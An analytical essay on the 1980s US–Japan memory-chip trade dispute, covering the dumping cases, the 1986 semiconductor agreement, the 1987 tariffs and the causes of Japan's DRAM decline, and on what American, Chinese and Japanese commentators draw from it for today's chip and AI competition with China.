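# Is the 1980s US–Japan chip rivalry a useful guide to the US–China AI contest?

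## What did the United States do about Japanese chips in the 1980s?

During a long trade dispute with Japan over chips in the 1980s, the United States used trade law, tariffs and a 1986 agreement to counter Japan's lead in memory chips. Japan later lost that lead, and analysts in the United States, China and Japan now cite the episode as a lesson for the contest over AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI models. American chip companies led the fight with Japan but opposed both the tariffs and the export controls that the United States aimed at China from 2018, according to Bown (2020), *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*.

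### Japan's rise in memory chips

The dispute centred on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chip in which a computer holds the data it is working on. DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985. They are standardised, so a buyer can swap one maker's DRAM for another's, and price matters more than it does for most chips. Each generation of DRAM holds four times as much as the last. The 16K chip (about 16,000 bits) appeared in 1976, the 64K in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the 1M in 1985. A firm has a few years to earn back what it spent on a generation before the next one replaces it.

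The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent, according to Irwin (1996), *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Irwin's political history is the fullest account of the dispute. Irwin wrote it partly as an insider, having worked in 1986–87 for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists had little sympathy for the industry's case.

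Investment explains much of the shift. Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chipmakers spent about 28 percent of their sales on new plant and equipment, while American chipmakers spent 16 percent. NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu were large electronics groups whose other businesses could support chipmaking in a bad year, and such groups often had an affiliated bank that kept lending. The smaller American specialists cut investment in every recession and then ran short of capacity in the recovery. Japanese firms filled the gap in the late 1970s and took 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. They kept investing through the next slump and had 70 percent of the 64K market by the end of 1981. A strong dollar and better quality also helped them. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones.

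Sources disagree about how much the Japanese government helped its chipmakers. Its trade and industry ministry, MITI, put $200 million into a joint research programme for the main chipmakers between 1976 and 1979. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 1992) treats the programme as part of a deliberate campaign that began with import barriers and forced licensing, and credits it with bringing out the 64K chip six months before American firms did. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) calls the ministry's role "wholly exaggerated". The sum was modest, and by 1986 the American government was spending ten times as much as Japan's on chip research, though mostly for defence. Still, a six-month lead is a real advantage when a product is profitable for about three years.

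### Dumping and the learning curve

Computer sales stalled in 1985 and chip prices collapsed. The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents by mid-1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, stayed in the business. The American industry accused its Japanese rivals of dumping.

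In its older sense, dumping means selling abroad for less than at home. American law also allowed officials to compare the export price with a "fair value" calculated from the maker's costs, and the chip cases rested on this second test. Micron even acknowledged in its complaint about the 64K chip that prices may have been slightly higher in the United States than in Japan (Flamm 1993, *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*).

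Comparing prices with costs is a poor test of dumping for chips. Chipmakers spend most of their money on design and factories before the first sale, so in a slump they lose less by selling at any price that covers their running costs than by stopping production. American chipmakers cut their prices in recessions for the same reason.

The other difficulty is the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a producer's total past output grows. Bown cites an estimate by Irwin and the economist Peter Klenow that DRAM costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of total output. At that rate, a chip that costs $10 to make when the firm has produced one million will cost $8 at two million, $6.40 at four million and $5.12 at eight million. A firm that charges $6 throughout sells below current cost until it has made nearly five million chips, and above it afterwards. Officials who compare price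 with cost in the first months will find dumping, but the firm can profit without driving out its rivals. If the curve holds from the first chip, its later profits will have repaid its early losses by about 16 million chips.

Economists call this forward pricing. In the standard model, which Michael Spence published in 1981, a firm that ignores its rivals' reactions sets its output by what the last chip will cost to make, since every chip it makes now lowers the cost of later ones. Flamm objects that this model implies a constant price over a chip's life, while real chip prices fall steeply at first and then level off, so he adds a limit on factory capacity. In the revised model, firms run their plants at full capacity at first, and the price falls as the share of working chips on each slice of silicon rises. Flamm then assumes that new firms enter until none earns more than a normal return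 over the chip's life. Average price must then equal average cost over that life, so under any ordinary accounting rule the price will be below full cost for some of that time, and a test based on full cost will eventually catch innocent firms.

Flamm leaves open whether the Japanese producers meant to drive rivals out. Under the model, a price below current running cost near the end of a chip's life is a warning sign, because too little future output remains for learning to justify it. The learning curve is therefore a weak defence for the 64K chip, which was six years old in 1985, and a better one for the 256K. The slump is a likelier explanation for the older chip's price. Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers, and Baldwin concludes in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the dumping was probably not predatory.

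### Petitions and the 1986 agreement

The American industry challenged Japan in two ways. On 14 June 1985 its lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, filed a petition over access to Japan's market under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. American firms had 83 percent of chip sales at home, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in other markets, but 11 percent in Japan. Their share there had hardly changed since Japan dropped its formal import quotas in 1975.

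The association could not name a current government measure that kept American chips out. It pointed instead to past policy, "buy Japan" attitudes and the structure of the industry, in which the ten largest firms made 80 percent of Japan's chips and used half of all the chips sold there. Irwin considers this evidence weak and notes that the same figures fit a simpler explanation, that each country's producers dominate their home market. Baldwin, who was critical of the agreement that followed, thought the Japanese market probably was closed.

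The dumping complaints followed within months. Firms such as IBM, which made chips for their own computers and bought many more, wanted cheap memory and kept the association from filing a complaint. Individual companies filed instead. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official, then urged the department to take the unusual step of opening a case itself, and it did. The dumping margin in each case is the gap between the import price and what officials judged to be fair value, expressed as a percentage.

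| Chip | Who brought the case | Date | Dumping margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAM | Micron | June 1985 | 11.9 to 35.3 percent (average 20.75), final |
| EPROM, a memory chip that keeps its data without power | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor | September 1985 | 21.7 to 188 percent, preliminary |
| 256K and larger DRAM | Commerce Department | December 1985 | 19.8 to 108.7 percent (average 39.7), preliminary |

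These margins do not establish that anyone sold at a loss. Irwin reports that the one Japanese firm with verifiable profit data for 64K chips had earned more than the 8 percent that the law treated as a minimum, and that officials then used this firm's profit rate to calculate fair value for the others. The trade commission split four to two on whether imports of the 64K chip had injured American producers. The dissenters noted that Japan's share of American consumption had fallen from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985.

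Duties would still follow automatically unless the two governments settled, and the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not open its market. Hardly anyone except Micron wanted the duties, because they would have made chips expensive in the United States while cheap Japanese chips took American firms' customers everywhere else. Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, and the governments signed it on 2 September. The United States suspended its cases, and Japan accepted three obligations.

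Japanese firms agreed to a price floor on chips they sold to the United States. Each firm reported its costs, and every quarter the Commerce Department calculated the average cost of each of the firm's products plus 8 percent profit. The firm could not export the product to the United States below this price, officially called the "foreign market value". Because the floors differed by company, an efficient producer could still undercut a less efficient one.

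The text was vaguer about third countries. Japan would monitor costs and export prices "in order to prevent dumping". American officials took this to mean that Japan had to stop cheap sales everywhere, but MITI later denied any such responsibility.

On access to Japan's market, the published text referred only to encouraging purchases. But in a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the market within five years, and added that it "considers that this can be realized". It was unclear whether this wording amounted to a promise. The secrecy made the quarrel worse, because Washington could not publicly cite the number to which it was holding Tokyo.

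### Enforcement and the 1987 tariffs

MITI now had to raise chipmakers' export prices, but it had no legal power over their output. It issued production forecasts as a hint and delayed export licences for firms that ignored them. Cheap chips still got out of Japan. Irwin recounts stories of traders who bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. About 25,000 chips fit in the boot of a car, so at a price gap of $2 each, a trip was worth upwards of $40,000. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured Oki Electric sales agents in Hong Kong into selling below the price floor, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators. Meanwhile, the foreign share of Japan's market had barely risen, from 8.5 percent before the agreement to 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986.

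On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of that to continued dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. They picked goods that the big chipmakers produced and that Americans could mostly buy elsewhere. Bown calculates that the tariffs covered less than 0.4 percent of American goods imports from Japan, but their political effect was disproportionately large. Japanese firms began to follow MITI's guidance, and some in the ministry were reportedly pleased that the threat backed it up. Washington lifted the tariffs tied to dumping in two steps by November 1987 and kept those on the other $165 million of goods until 1991.

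### Prices, profits and losses

MITI relied mainly on production cuts. Their size is uncertain. Irwin describes guidance in February 1987 to reduce output by 10 percent, whereas Bartl, drawing on the business press, gives 32 percent before the tariffs and about 50 percent after them. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory chips of that age normally keep getting cheaper.

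The cuts caused only part of the rise. American demand for DRAMs jumped 30 percent in mid-1987 as the computer industry recovered, just as Japanese supply shrank. Irwin thinks the surge in demand was the main cause. The timing supports this, since the shortage ended only when computer sales weakened in mid-1989, long after MITI's controls were strictest. Bartl mentions other strains on supply, including a natural disaster at a Hitachi factory and the changeover to the 1M chip.

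Demand alone cannot explain the price rise either. Long-term contract prices inside Japan barely moved while export prices soared, which is hard to explain by a worldwide shortage alone. EPROMs were under the same system of price floors but had no similar price rise. American firms had never stopped making them, and Japan's share of that market was much lower. The floors themselves cannot have set the DRAM price, which climbed far above them. Most likely, the boom would have raised prices anyway, and the cuts made the rise larger and longer. A new chip factory took a year or more to build, so the investment that Japanese firms held back in 1987 reduced capacity in 1988. No study in this literature has estimated how much of the rise came from the boom and how much from the cuts.

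Chip producers gained from higher prices, and American buyers lost. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion on 1M DRAMs in 1988. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits that year, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Higher prices hastened the entry of South Korean firms, but no American firm that had left the DRAM business came back. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, in which American chip producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion. On those figures, the United States was some $940 million worse off, and most of the money went to the firms it had accused of dumping. Hufbauer and Elliott also calculated that the agreement created about 2,300 extra chip jobs. By another estimate, one job in computer manufacturing was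 lost for each job saved in DRAMs.

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, reaches the same conclusion through a different argument. The price floor did not account for the learning curve, so it guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of them Japanese. It also did not apply inside Japan, where computer makers kept buying chips at lower prices than their American competitors could get.

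### The computer makers' revolt and the 1991 revision

American computer companies had not expected memory to become so expensive and scarce. Memory rose to nearly half the cost of a microcomputer, according to Bartl, and Sun Microsystems built up a five-month backlog on one of its workstations because it could not get enough DRAMs. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group that first worked on the chip agreement. The agreement's pledge on exports to third countries had already ended. The European Community had complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade rules of the time, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's control of export prices to other markets broke those rules.

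American chipmakers and computer makers wanted opposite things, so the US trade representative told them to settle it between themselves. In October 1990, the chipmakers agreed to give up the price floors, and the computer makers, who did not object to more chip sales in Japan, backed the 20 percent target. The revised agreement of June 1991 followed that deal closely. It required Japanese firms to keep cost records and provide them within fourteen days of any new dumping complaint. It also included the target from the secret letter, with a deadline at the end of 1992 and a statement that the target was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". In return, the United States removed the remaining 1987 tariffs.

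The foreign share of Japan's market was 13.4 percent in early 1991. Almost everyone expected it to fall short of the target, but it reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin gives most of the credit to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to the larger presence that American firms had built up in Japan. He finds little evidence that Japanese demand had simply shifted towards the chips that Americans made best. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a free-market think tank's brief against renewal, credits private companies' own initiatives instead. By the time it was published, the foreign share had passed 29 percent, well above the target, so the brief's explanation is more convincing for the later years than for 1992.

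## Did American pressure cause Japan's decline in memory chips?

Japanese firms made about three-quarters of the world's DRAMs when the two governments signed the 1986 agreement, and less than a fifth by 2001. Rakesh Kumar, a professor and chip-company founder, blames the US government for the decline. In *The Endless Chip War* (2026), an interview from October, Kumar says the United States used trade and geopolitical measures "to kill Japanese chip competition". As evidence, Kumar links to a presidential memorandum on the agreement, which documents American policy but cannot show its effect.

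Some Chinese and Japanese writers hold the same view. Zhang Monan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, wrote in Caixin Global's *China Has to Learn From Past U.S. Trade War With Japan* that observers generally agree the 1986 agreement let Taiwan and South Korea overtake Japan. Zhang does not name these observers, and puts Japan's share of world chip production in 1987 at 20 percent, less than half the figure in most sources. In Japan, SEAJ Journal's *ロバート・ノイスの逆襲* (2013) ("Robert Noyce's Counterattack") says the American chip lobby, which Intel's co-founder Noyce helped set up in 1977, removed the Japanese threat over about fifteen years.

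### Japan's market share over time

Japan's decline in memory chips did follow American pressure, but slowly. The figures below come mainly from Irwin; from *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025); and from two Japanese studies by Tanimitsu (谷光), *90年代後半の日本半導体産業の特色* on the industry in the late 1990s and *90年代日本半導体産業後退原因の一考察* on why it declined.

| Year | Japan's share of DRAMs | Japan's share of all chips |
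|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 25 to 30 percent | no figure |
| 1986 | about 75 percent | 48 percent |
| 1987–89 | 80 percent or more | just over 50 percent |
| 1993 | lower, but still first | below the American share of 41.9 percent |
| 2001 | under 20 percent | just under 30 percent |

The agreement did not immediately drive Japan out of the DRAM business. Estimates of Japan's market share vary, and *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* (Akabane, 2026) puts it at only about 50 percent in the mid-1980s. But the order of events is fairly clear. Japan's share was still rising in 1987, the year of the American tariffs, and Japanese firms kept their lead until early 1996, more than four years after the price floors ended.

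American pressure could still have done damage that took years to appear. New factories are slow to build, and a newcomer may need several generations of chips to catch up, so help that Korean firms received in 1988 might not change market shares until the mid-1990s. It is also hard to separate the causes by date, because the yen's rise, the agreement and Samsung's expansion all came within a few years of each other.

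Japan also suffered two declines that many accounts treat as one. It lost to South Korea in DRAMs, while in chips as a whole it lost first to the United States, which regained the lead in 1993, a year after Intel passed NEC as the largest chipmaker. The American recovery came from processors and other specialised chips, and Irwin thinks the agreement contributed little to it. Tanimitsu points out that Intel and Texas Instruments specialised because Japanese competition in DRAMs left them little choice.

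### What the agreement did to Japanese firms

Economists who studied the agreement found that its price floors helped the Japanese firms they were meant to restrain. Baldwin argued in 1990 that the floors forced chipmakers to cut capacity and turned the memory market into a cartel. Most of the extra profit went to Japanese firms.

Flamm developed the cartel argument in a 1996 book, *Mismanaged Trade*, which the political scientist Jeffrey Hart reviewed in "Flawed Policy" for *Issues in Science and Technology*. Flamm found wide gaps between the spot prices of chips in North America, Western Europe and Asia. In an open market, traders would have closed these gaps by buying chips where they were cheap and selling them where they were expensive. Flamm traced the gaps to cuts in Japanese investment, which MITI organised at first and the firms later continued on their own. Hart found the evidence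 convincing. The price gaps alone would not prove a private cartel, since export licensing could also produce them, but Flamm also had supporting evidence from press reports and interviews. If the firms did keep restricting supply after MITI stopped asking them to, they presumably found it profitable.

According to Bown, Japanese firms spent some of the money on research and equipment for the next generation of chips, so for a few years American policy helped them finance their lead.

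Akabane argues, on the contrary, that the price floors weakened Japan by limiting how its firms could set prices. That is plausible for a slump, when a firm might want to sell below its floor, but it does not fit 1988, when DRAM prices were far above the floors.

The 20 percent target for foreign chips did more obvious harm. Flamm found that American sales in Japan rose for every type of device, and many of those sales would otherwise have gone to Japanese firms. The foreign share of Japan's market grew by about 12 percentage points between late 1986 and late 1992. If we assume for illustration that Japan was buying a third of the world's chips, those 12 points were worth about 4 points of the world market. Japan's share of all chips fell by about ten points between 1988 and 1994, according to TechInsights' *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*. The target could explain a good part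 of that early decline, but its effect was much too small to explain the collapse in DRAMs.

### How the agreement helped South Korea

The agreement probably hurt Japan most by helping its Korean competitors. Samsung, already a successful maker of consumer electronics, decided in 1983 to enter the DRAM business and licensed technology from Micron. It was ready to sell DRAM when Japanese supply tightened and prices rose in 1987 and 1988.

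High prices matter so much to a newcomer because of the learning curve. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of total output, a firm that has made an eighth as many chips as the leader is three doublings behind, and its unit cost is nearly twice as high (1 ÷ 0.8³ ≈ 1.95). At normal prices it loses money on every chip until it catches up, but a shortage can raise prices enough for it to make a profit while it learns. The real gap was probably smaller, because Irwin and Klenow found that some of what one firm learned spread to others, even across borders.

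South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989. This figure fits the argument best, but Bown warns that the United States changed how it classified imports between those two years, and that the old and new categories do not match exactly. The figure also covers all chips, so it is only a rough guide to DRAMs. Still, the new categories do not explain the whole rise, since Korea's share stayed high and peaked at 16 to 18 percent between 1995 and 2000.

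Negrine and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation. Korean firms had no price floors, so they could undercut Japanese firms that did. That advantage could have mattered only when market prices were near the floors, and they weren't during the shortage.

Korean growth had other causes too, and Americans noticed it early. The *SEAJ Journal* article that credits the American lobby with Japan's defeat also quotes a biography of Andy Grove, then Intel's president, about a conversation he had with Noyce in 1986. Noyce thought Japanese firms had sold cheaply to win market share and expected to profit later, but that Korean firms were already taking away that chance. They spoke before the agreement could have had much effect.

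The United States soon imposed duties on South Korean memory chips too, after Micron filed a dumping complaint against Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar in 1992. The duties lasted until 2000, and Korean firms also had to raise their prices in Europe, but they kept growing. By about 2000, Samsung, Hynix (formed from the chip businesses of Hyundai and LG, formerly Goldstar), Micron and Germany's Infineon supplied 80 percent of the world's DRAMs. Korea never faced a market-share target like Japan's, but its experience makes it hard to believe that American trade measures were enough to destroy a memory industry. More likely, the shortage of 1987–88 brought forward a Korean challenge that was already coming.

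### Other causes of the decline

The yen's rise is another possible explanation for Japan's decline, and the one closest in time to the agreement. In September 1985 five large economies agreed in the Plaza Accord to lower the dollar, and the yen nearly doubled in value. A chip that had cost the equivalent of $2 to make in Japan now cost nearly $4, unless its maker found savings. Negrine and colleagues argue that this also left less profit for new factories. Yet Japan's DRAM share kept rising for at least two years, because most American firms had left the business and Korean output was still small, so buyers had few other suppliers. The strong yen probably hurt more once Samsung could offer the same chip. American pressure was partly responsible for the yen's rise, too, though the rise affected every Japanese exporter.

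Japan had won the DRAM market by investing through slumps, and lost it when Korean firms did the same. Akabane dates Japan's failure to keep investing to the early 1990s, when its stock and property bubble burst and investment stagnated while Samsung spent heavily with government support. Negrine and colleagues think that bank-backed Japanese groups coped with the cost of each new generation of chips through the 1990s. Either way, the two countries responded differently to the slump of 2001. Japan's five big electronics groups made a combined operating loss of ¥492 billion, and their chip divisions lost ¥504 billion, according to the industry veteran Tsugio Makimoto's memoir, *がんばれ！ニッポン半導体* (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan). One chip executive told Makimoto that colleagues now treated people like him as traitors to the company. The groups separated or merged their chip businesses, while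 in South Korea, banks that the state had taken over after the 1997 financial crisis rescued Hynix.

The same group structure had been Japan's advantage in the 1980s, but by the 1990s a factory cost far more. The structure cannot be the whole explanation, because Samsung also belonged to a large group and its owners were willing to keep paying for factories.

Demand changed as well. Japanese firms had built their reputation on high-quality DRAMs for mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used. In the 1990s the growth was in personal computers, whose makers wanted cheap memory, and Korean firms supplied it. Akabane considers Japan's slow response a major cause of its decline. In *半導体産業における日本勢の盛衰要因を探る*, a study of the industry's rise and fall, the economist Hiroyuki Chuma adds that the DRAM market began to change much faster and that the manufacturing processes became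 more complex.

Many accounts attribute Japan's decline mainly to the split between chip design and manufacture, which is a good explanation for its weakness in processors and other logic chips but a poor one for its decline in DRAMs. In 1987 the Taiwanese company TSMC began making chips to other firms' designs, which allowed small companies to design chips without owning a factory. Japanese groups went on doing both. NBR's *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance* lists this as the first reason for Japan's failure. But their rivals in memory, Samsung and Micron, also designed and made their own chips, just as Hitachi and NEC did.

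Software raises a similar problem. Arora, Branstetter and Drev, in *Going Soft*, compared large listed information technology firms in the United States and Japan between 1983 and 2004. They measured how much hardware innovation depended on software by how often hardware patents cited software patents. Allowing for the growing number of software patents, a patent granted in 2003 was about 3.2 times as likely to cite a software patent as one granted in 1990. Japanese inventors cited software patents significantly less than others did.

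Arora and colleagues then compared how many patents firms obtained for their research spending, and how highly the stock market valued that spending. American firms pulled ahead on both measures, especially in the fields that relied most on software. Much of the gap in market value disappeared when the researchers accounted for each firm's use of software. They suspect that Japan lacked software engineers, whom American firms could recruit from abroad. Consistent with this, Japanese companies' research in the United States used much more software than their research at home. This evidence is stronger than that for most explanations of the decline. But it compares Japan with the United States across a whole sector, whereas DRAMs are standardised parts that Japan lost mainly to South Korea.

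Korean investment and the move to cheap PC memory are the most convincing causes of Japan's decline in DRAMs. The stronger yen and the shortage that followed the agreement made both harder for Japan to withstand.

### The Plaza Accord and the Chinese reading

In China, the Plaza Accord is the better-known warning. Chinese critics of the accord say that Japan gave in to an American demand and that this led to decades of stagnation. In 2018 Cui Tiankai, then China's ambassador in Washington, told Americans to give up the illusion that they could impose another Plaza Accord on China.

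The argument returned in 2026, when European politicians complained about China's trade surplus. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that China's currency was undervalued by as much as 30 percent and cited the Plaza Accord as a solution. In June, Global Times' *The world does not need a new 'Plaza Accord'* (2026) replied that the accord had brought Japan a long recession without eliminating America's deficit. The US goods deficit with Japan was about $46 billion in 1985 and over $55 billion in each of the next two years. The editorial added that "Today's China is not the Japan of the past", saying that China has a larger economy and more freedom to set its own policy.

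China Daily's *A new Plaza Accord won't fix global imbalances* (2026), by Liang Yan, made a more technical case in September. China had a current account surplus of $735 billion in 2025, but money also flowed out through investment abroad, so the surplus did not push the currency up. Both articles are about exchange rates. Only Zhang's article for Caixin applies the warning to chips. It treats the 1986 agreement as an early version of the tactics Washington now uses against China.

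Michael Pettis, an American economist at Peking University, rejects the Chinese account in *The Plaza Accord and Its Relevance for China* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). Pettis writes that Japan had itself intervened for years to keep the dollar high, so it could hardly call intervention to lower it a violation of its sovereignty. Many Japanese officials also wanted change. In 1986 a commission set up by the prime minister and led by Haruo Maekawa concluded that Japan had to stop relying on export surpluses. Households needed a larger share of national income so that they could buy more of what Japan made. Pettis thinks the government instead responded to the slowdown with more credit and investment, which made the imbalance worse.

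The dates give this some support. According to a column in AJOT, a transport trade journal, the Bank of Japan cut its interest rate from 5 percent in November 1985 to 2.5 percent in March 1987 and did not raise it for another two years. Toyoo Gyoten, a Japanese official who worked on the accord, says in *40 Years After Plaza Accord, Global Trade Imbalances Still a Tough Issue* that the negotiators did not discuss monetary policy, though Washington could still have asked for lower rates later. The AJOT column also questions whether low interest rates cause bubbles at all. If they don't, both Pettis's argument and China's are weaker.

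Pettis (2010), however, wrote that Japan could not have refused a stronger yen, because countries with trade surpluses have no bargaining power in a trade war. This concedes part of the Chinese complaint. It is compatible with his view that Japan was free to choose if Japan had no choice about the yen but could choose how to respond. That response matters for chips because the collapse of the resulting bubble cut into investment just as Samsung was expanding.

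Chinese writers do not all blame the accord. The economist Andy Xie argues in *China must draw the right lessons from Japan's trade war* that the accord left the yen fairly valued and that Japanese exports continued to boom. Xie attributes the property bubble to Japan's long-fixed exchange rate. This is doubtful, since the yen had floated since 1973, more than a decade before the worst of the bubble. But Xie's advice, that China should develop its own technology, is close to Zhang's, even though they hold opposite views of what happened to Japan. Their recommendations may therefore depend less on the history than they seem to.

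### How the Japanese explain the lost lead

Japanese accounts usually treat American pressure as one of several causes. Tadahiro Kuroda, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Japan Times (2024) that trade friction was "a trigger but not the ultimate cause". The investment a chipmaker needed grew from billions of yen to hundreds of billions, and Kuroda thinks this became too much for Japanese electronics firms.

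In *Rise and Fall of Japanese Semiconductors*, a series of articles from 2006 to 2008 by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Makimoto listed seven causes of the decline. Most were Japanese failures to adapt to changes such as personal computers, processors and contract manufacturing. In his account, American pressure contributed through its effect on the Japanese government. After Americans attacked MITI's joint research programme of the late 1970s, Japan ran no similar project until 1995, while other countries copied the idea. Under the 1986 agreement, officials urged Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. Makimoto believed this attitude had survived in government for twenty years.

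If Makimoto is right, Washington did lasting harm by making Japan's government afraid to help its own industry. But Negrine and colleagues note that Japanese firms had never sent their best people to joint projects and resisted government direction once they could compete without it, so the projects might have lapsed anyway. Tanimitsu describes a related change among chipmakers, who lost their ambition and aggressiveness after the trade dispute. Makimoto and Tanimitsu, both Japanese specialists, independently describe a similar loss of confidence, though it can't be measured.

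Japan's current chip policy reflects these explanations. The economy ministry, METI, published a chip strategy in June 2021 that included a partnership with the United States on next-generation chips, according to CSIS's *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*. The government acknowledged that this might be Japan's "last chance" to win a strong position. *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), a policy paper from the industry association JEITA, says that people used to mock Japan's chip policy as slow, small and unrealistic, and praises the new policy for its speed, funding and foreign partners. The government had aimed to triple domestic chip sales to ¥15 trillion by 2030, and the association expects a new target of ¥40 trillion for 2040.

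The two main projects break with the old habit of keeping everything within one Japanese group. TSMC makes chips in Kumamoto in a joint venture with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso. Rapidus, a new company in Hokkaido, has made a prototype of an advanced "2-nanometre" logic chip and plans to start manufacturing in 2027. An expert writing for the think tank NIRA (2023) supports the general approach, arguing that no country can make chips entirely alone and that Japan can concentrate on memory, materials and equipment.

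Akabane approves of the Kumamoto plant, whose less advanced chips go into Japanese cars and electronics, but doubts that Rapidus, which plans to make 2-nanometre chips, will do much to secure Japan's chip supply. Hardly any Japanese industry uses such chips, so even if Rapidus masters the manufacturing, most of its customers would probably be American. Demand also mattered in the 1990s, when Japan fell behind partly because it was slow to make the memory that personal computers needed.

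## What lessons do Americans draw for competing with China?

Americans who cite the chip dispute with Japan mostly agree that the United States won it, but they disagree about how. Some credit government pressure on Tokyo. Others credit the American companies that moved into more profitable chips, or public spending on research. Each explanation supports a different policy towards China.

### Clyde Prestowitz and the case for pressure

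Clyde Prestowitz has argued for pressure since the early 1980s. He was counselor to the secretary of commerce under Reagan, took part in trade negotiations with Japan and later founded the Economic Strategy Institute, a research firm, according to The Wire China's *Clyde Prestowitz on the China Fallacy* (2021).

Prestowitz had seen talks achieve little without a threat behind them. Irwin quotes his account of two rounds of negotiation in 1982 and 1983, in which other departments would not let the American team ask for a market share, collect price data or even hint at retaliation. The talks produced lower tariffs and a confidential note in which MITI's negotiator promised to "encourage" Japan's big chip users to buy American. The American share of Japan's market stayed near 10 percent. In 1985 Prestowitz proposed that the government bring its own dumping case, because "shock treatment was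 needed" to give it leverage.

Later events partly support his view. The foreign share of Japan's market grew only after Washington had brought cases, signed an agreement and imposed tariffs. But Japan may have been less closed than the figures suggested. Government economists pointed out at the time that foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the market, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for their own use. The American industry excluded such chips when it measured its home market.

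In his 1988 book, *Trading Places*, Prestowitz warned that the United States risked becoming an economic colony of Japan, which had built "a kind of automatic wealth machine". A year later he predicted that Japanese firms would take over the computer industry as they had taken over television. The Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, a free-market critique, lists errors in such forecasts. Prestowitz had cited high-definition television as proof that America was falling behind, but Japan had backed an analogue standard and gave it up in 1994 for the digital one that American developers favoured. Another criticism in the paper is that his recent book on China, *The World Turned Upside Down*, merely applies the old argument to a new country.

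Prestowitz thinks China owes its success to its government, as Japan did. In *Chips As Usual*, an essay defending the CHIPS Act, he writes that MITI sent Japan's chip users written instructions to buy Japanese and directed banks to lend to chipmakers at low rates. The head of Intel's Japanese business kept what he called a "waterfall map", which showed sales climbing when Intel introduced a chip and plunging when a Japanese version appeared. This fits a "buy Japanese" policy, but it would also fit ordinary competition if the Japanese version was cheaper.

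Prestowitz later saw China try to attract the same company, Intel. Its executives told Chinese officials that a new factory would cost about $6 billion, and the officials offered free land, $1 billion in grants, subsidised utilities and ten years of tax breaks. Intel did build a factory in China, but not its most advanced kind.

In the 1980s Prestowitz, the best-known advocate of pressure on Japan, wanted to force it to buy more American chips. He now expects American companies to lose market share in China whatever Washington does, because the Communist Party is committed to self-sufficiency, so he wants to subsidise factories in the United States instead. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, suggest that Japan was different partly because it relied on the United States for military protection.

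Prestowitz still defends what pressure achieved in 1986. In December 2021 Chad Bown criticised managed trade in The Wall Street Journal, and Prestowitz answered with a letter about the chip agreement. Irwin took Bown's side in a Twitter thread. He recognised the Commerce Department's view in the letter and summed it up as wanting Japan to raise its prices rather than sell less. Irwin saw this as price-fixing that helped Taiwanese and Korean firms start production. Lincicome (2022), another critic of the agreement, replied that higher chip prices had also pushed part of the American personal computer industry abroad.

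Irwin also recalled that in 1982 the Commerce Department told Tokyo it was inclined to monitor Japanese chip prices, and Japanese firms reduced their exports. Within months the Justice Department was investigating whether those firms had colluded to raise prices. Bown and Wang describe a similar conflict in the early 2000s. The United States put duties on Korean memory chips because subsidies had made them too cheap, while its antitrust officials prosecuted Samsung, Hynix and Infineon for conspiring to raise memory prices.

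The main objection to pressure is that a government can force prices or market shares to change without controlling who benefits. In 1986 the benefits went largely to Japanese producers and then to Korean ones. A government that used the same methods on Chinese chips today could end up helping a third country's firms, or Chinese firms themselves.

### A 1986 agreement for Taiwan?

Some admirers of the 1986 agreement care more about how it was negotiated and enforced than about its terms. On 3 March 2025, TSMC announced at the White House that it would spend $100 billion on three chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. Taiwan's president explained the decision to the public only days later. The Diplomat's *The Case for a Taiwan-US Semiconductor Agreement*, published that month, objected that Trump had bypassed Taiwan's government and put pressure on a single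 company. It argued that the 1986 agreement was a better precedent because two governments had negotiated it and put it in writing, and Reagan had lifted tariffs in proportion to Japan's compliance.

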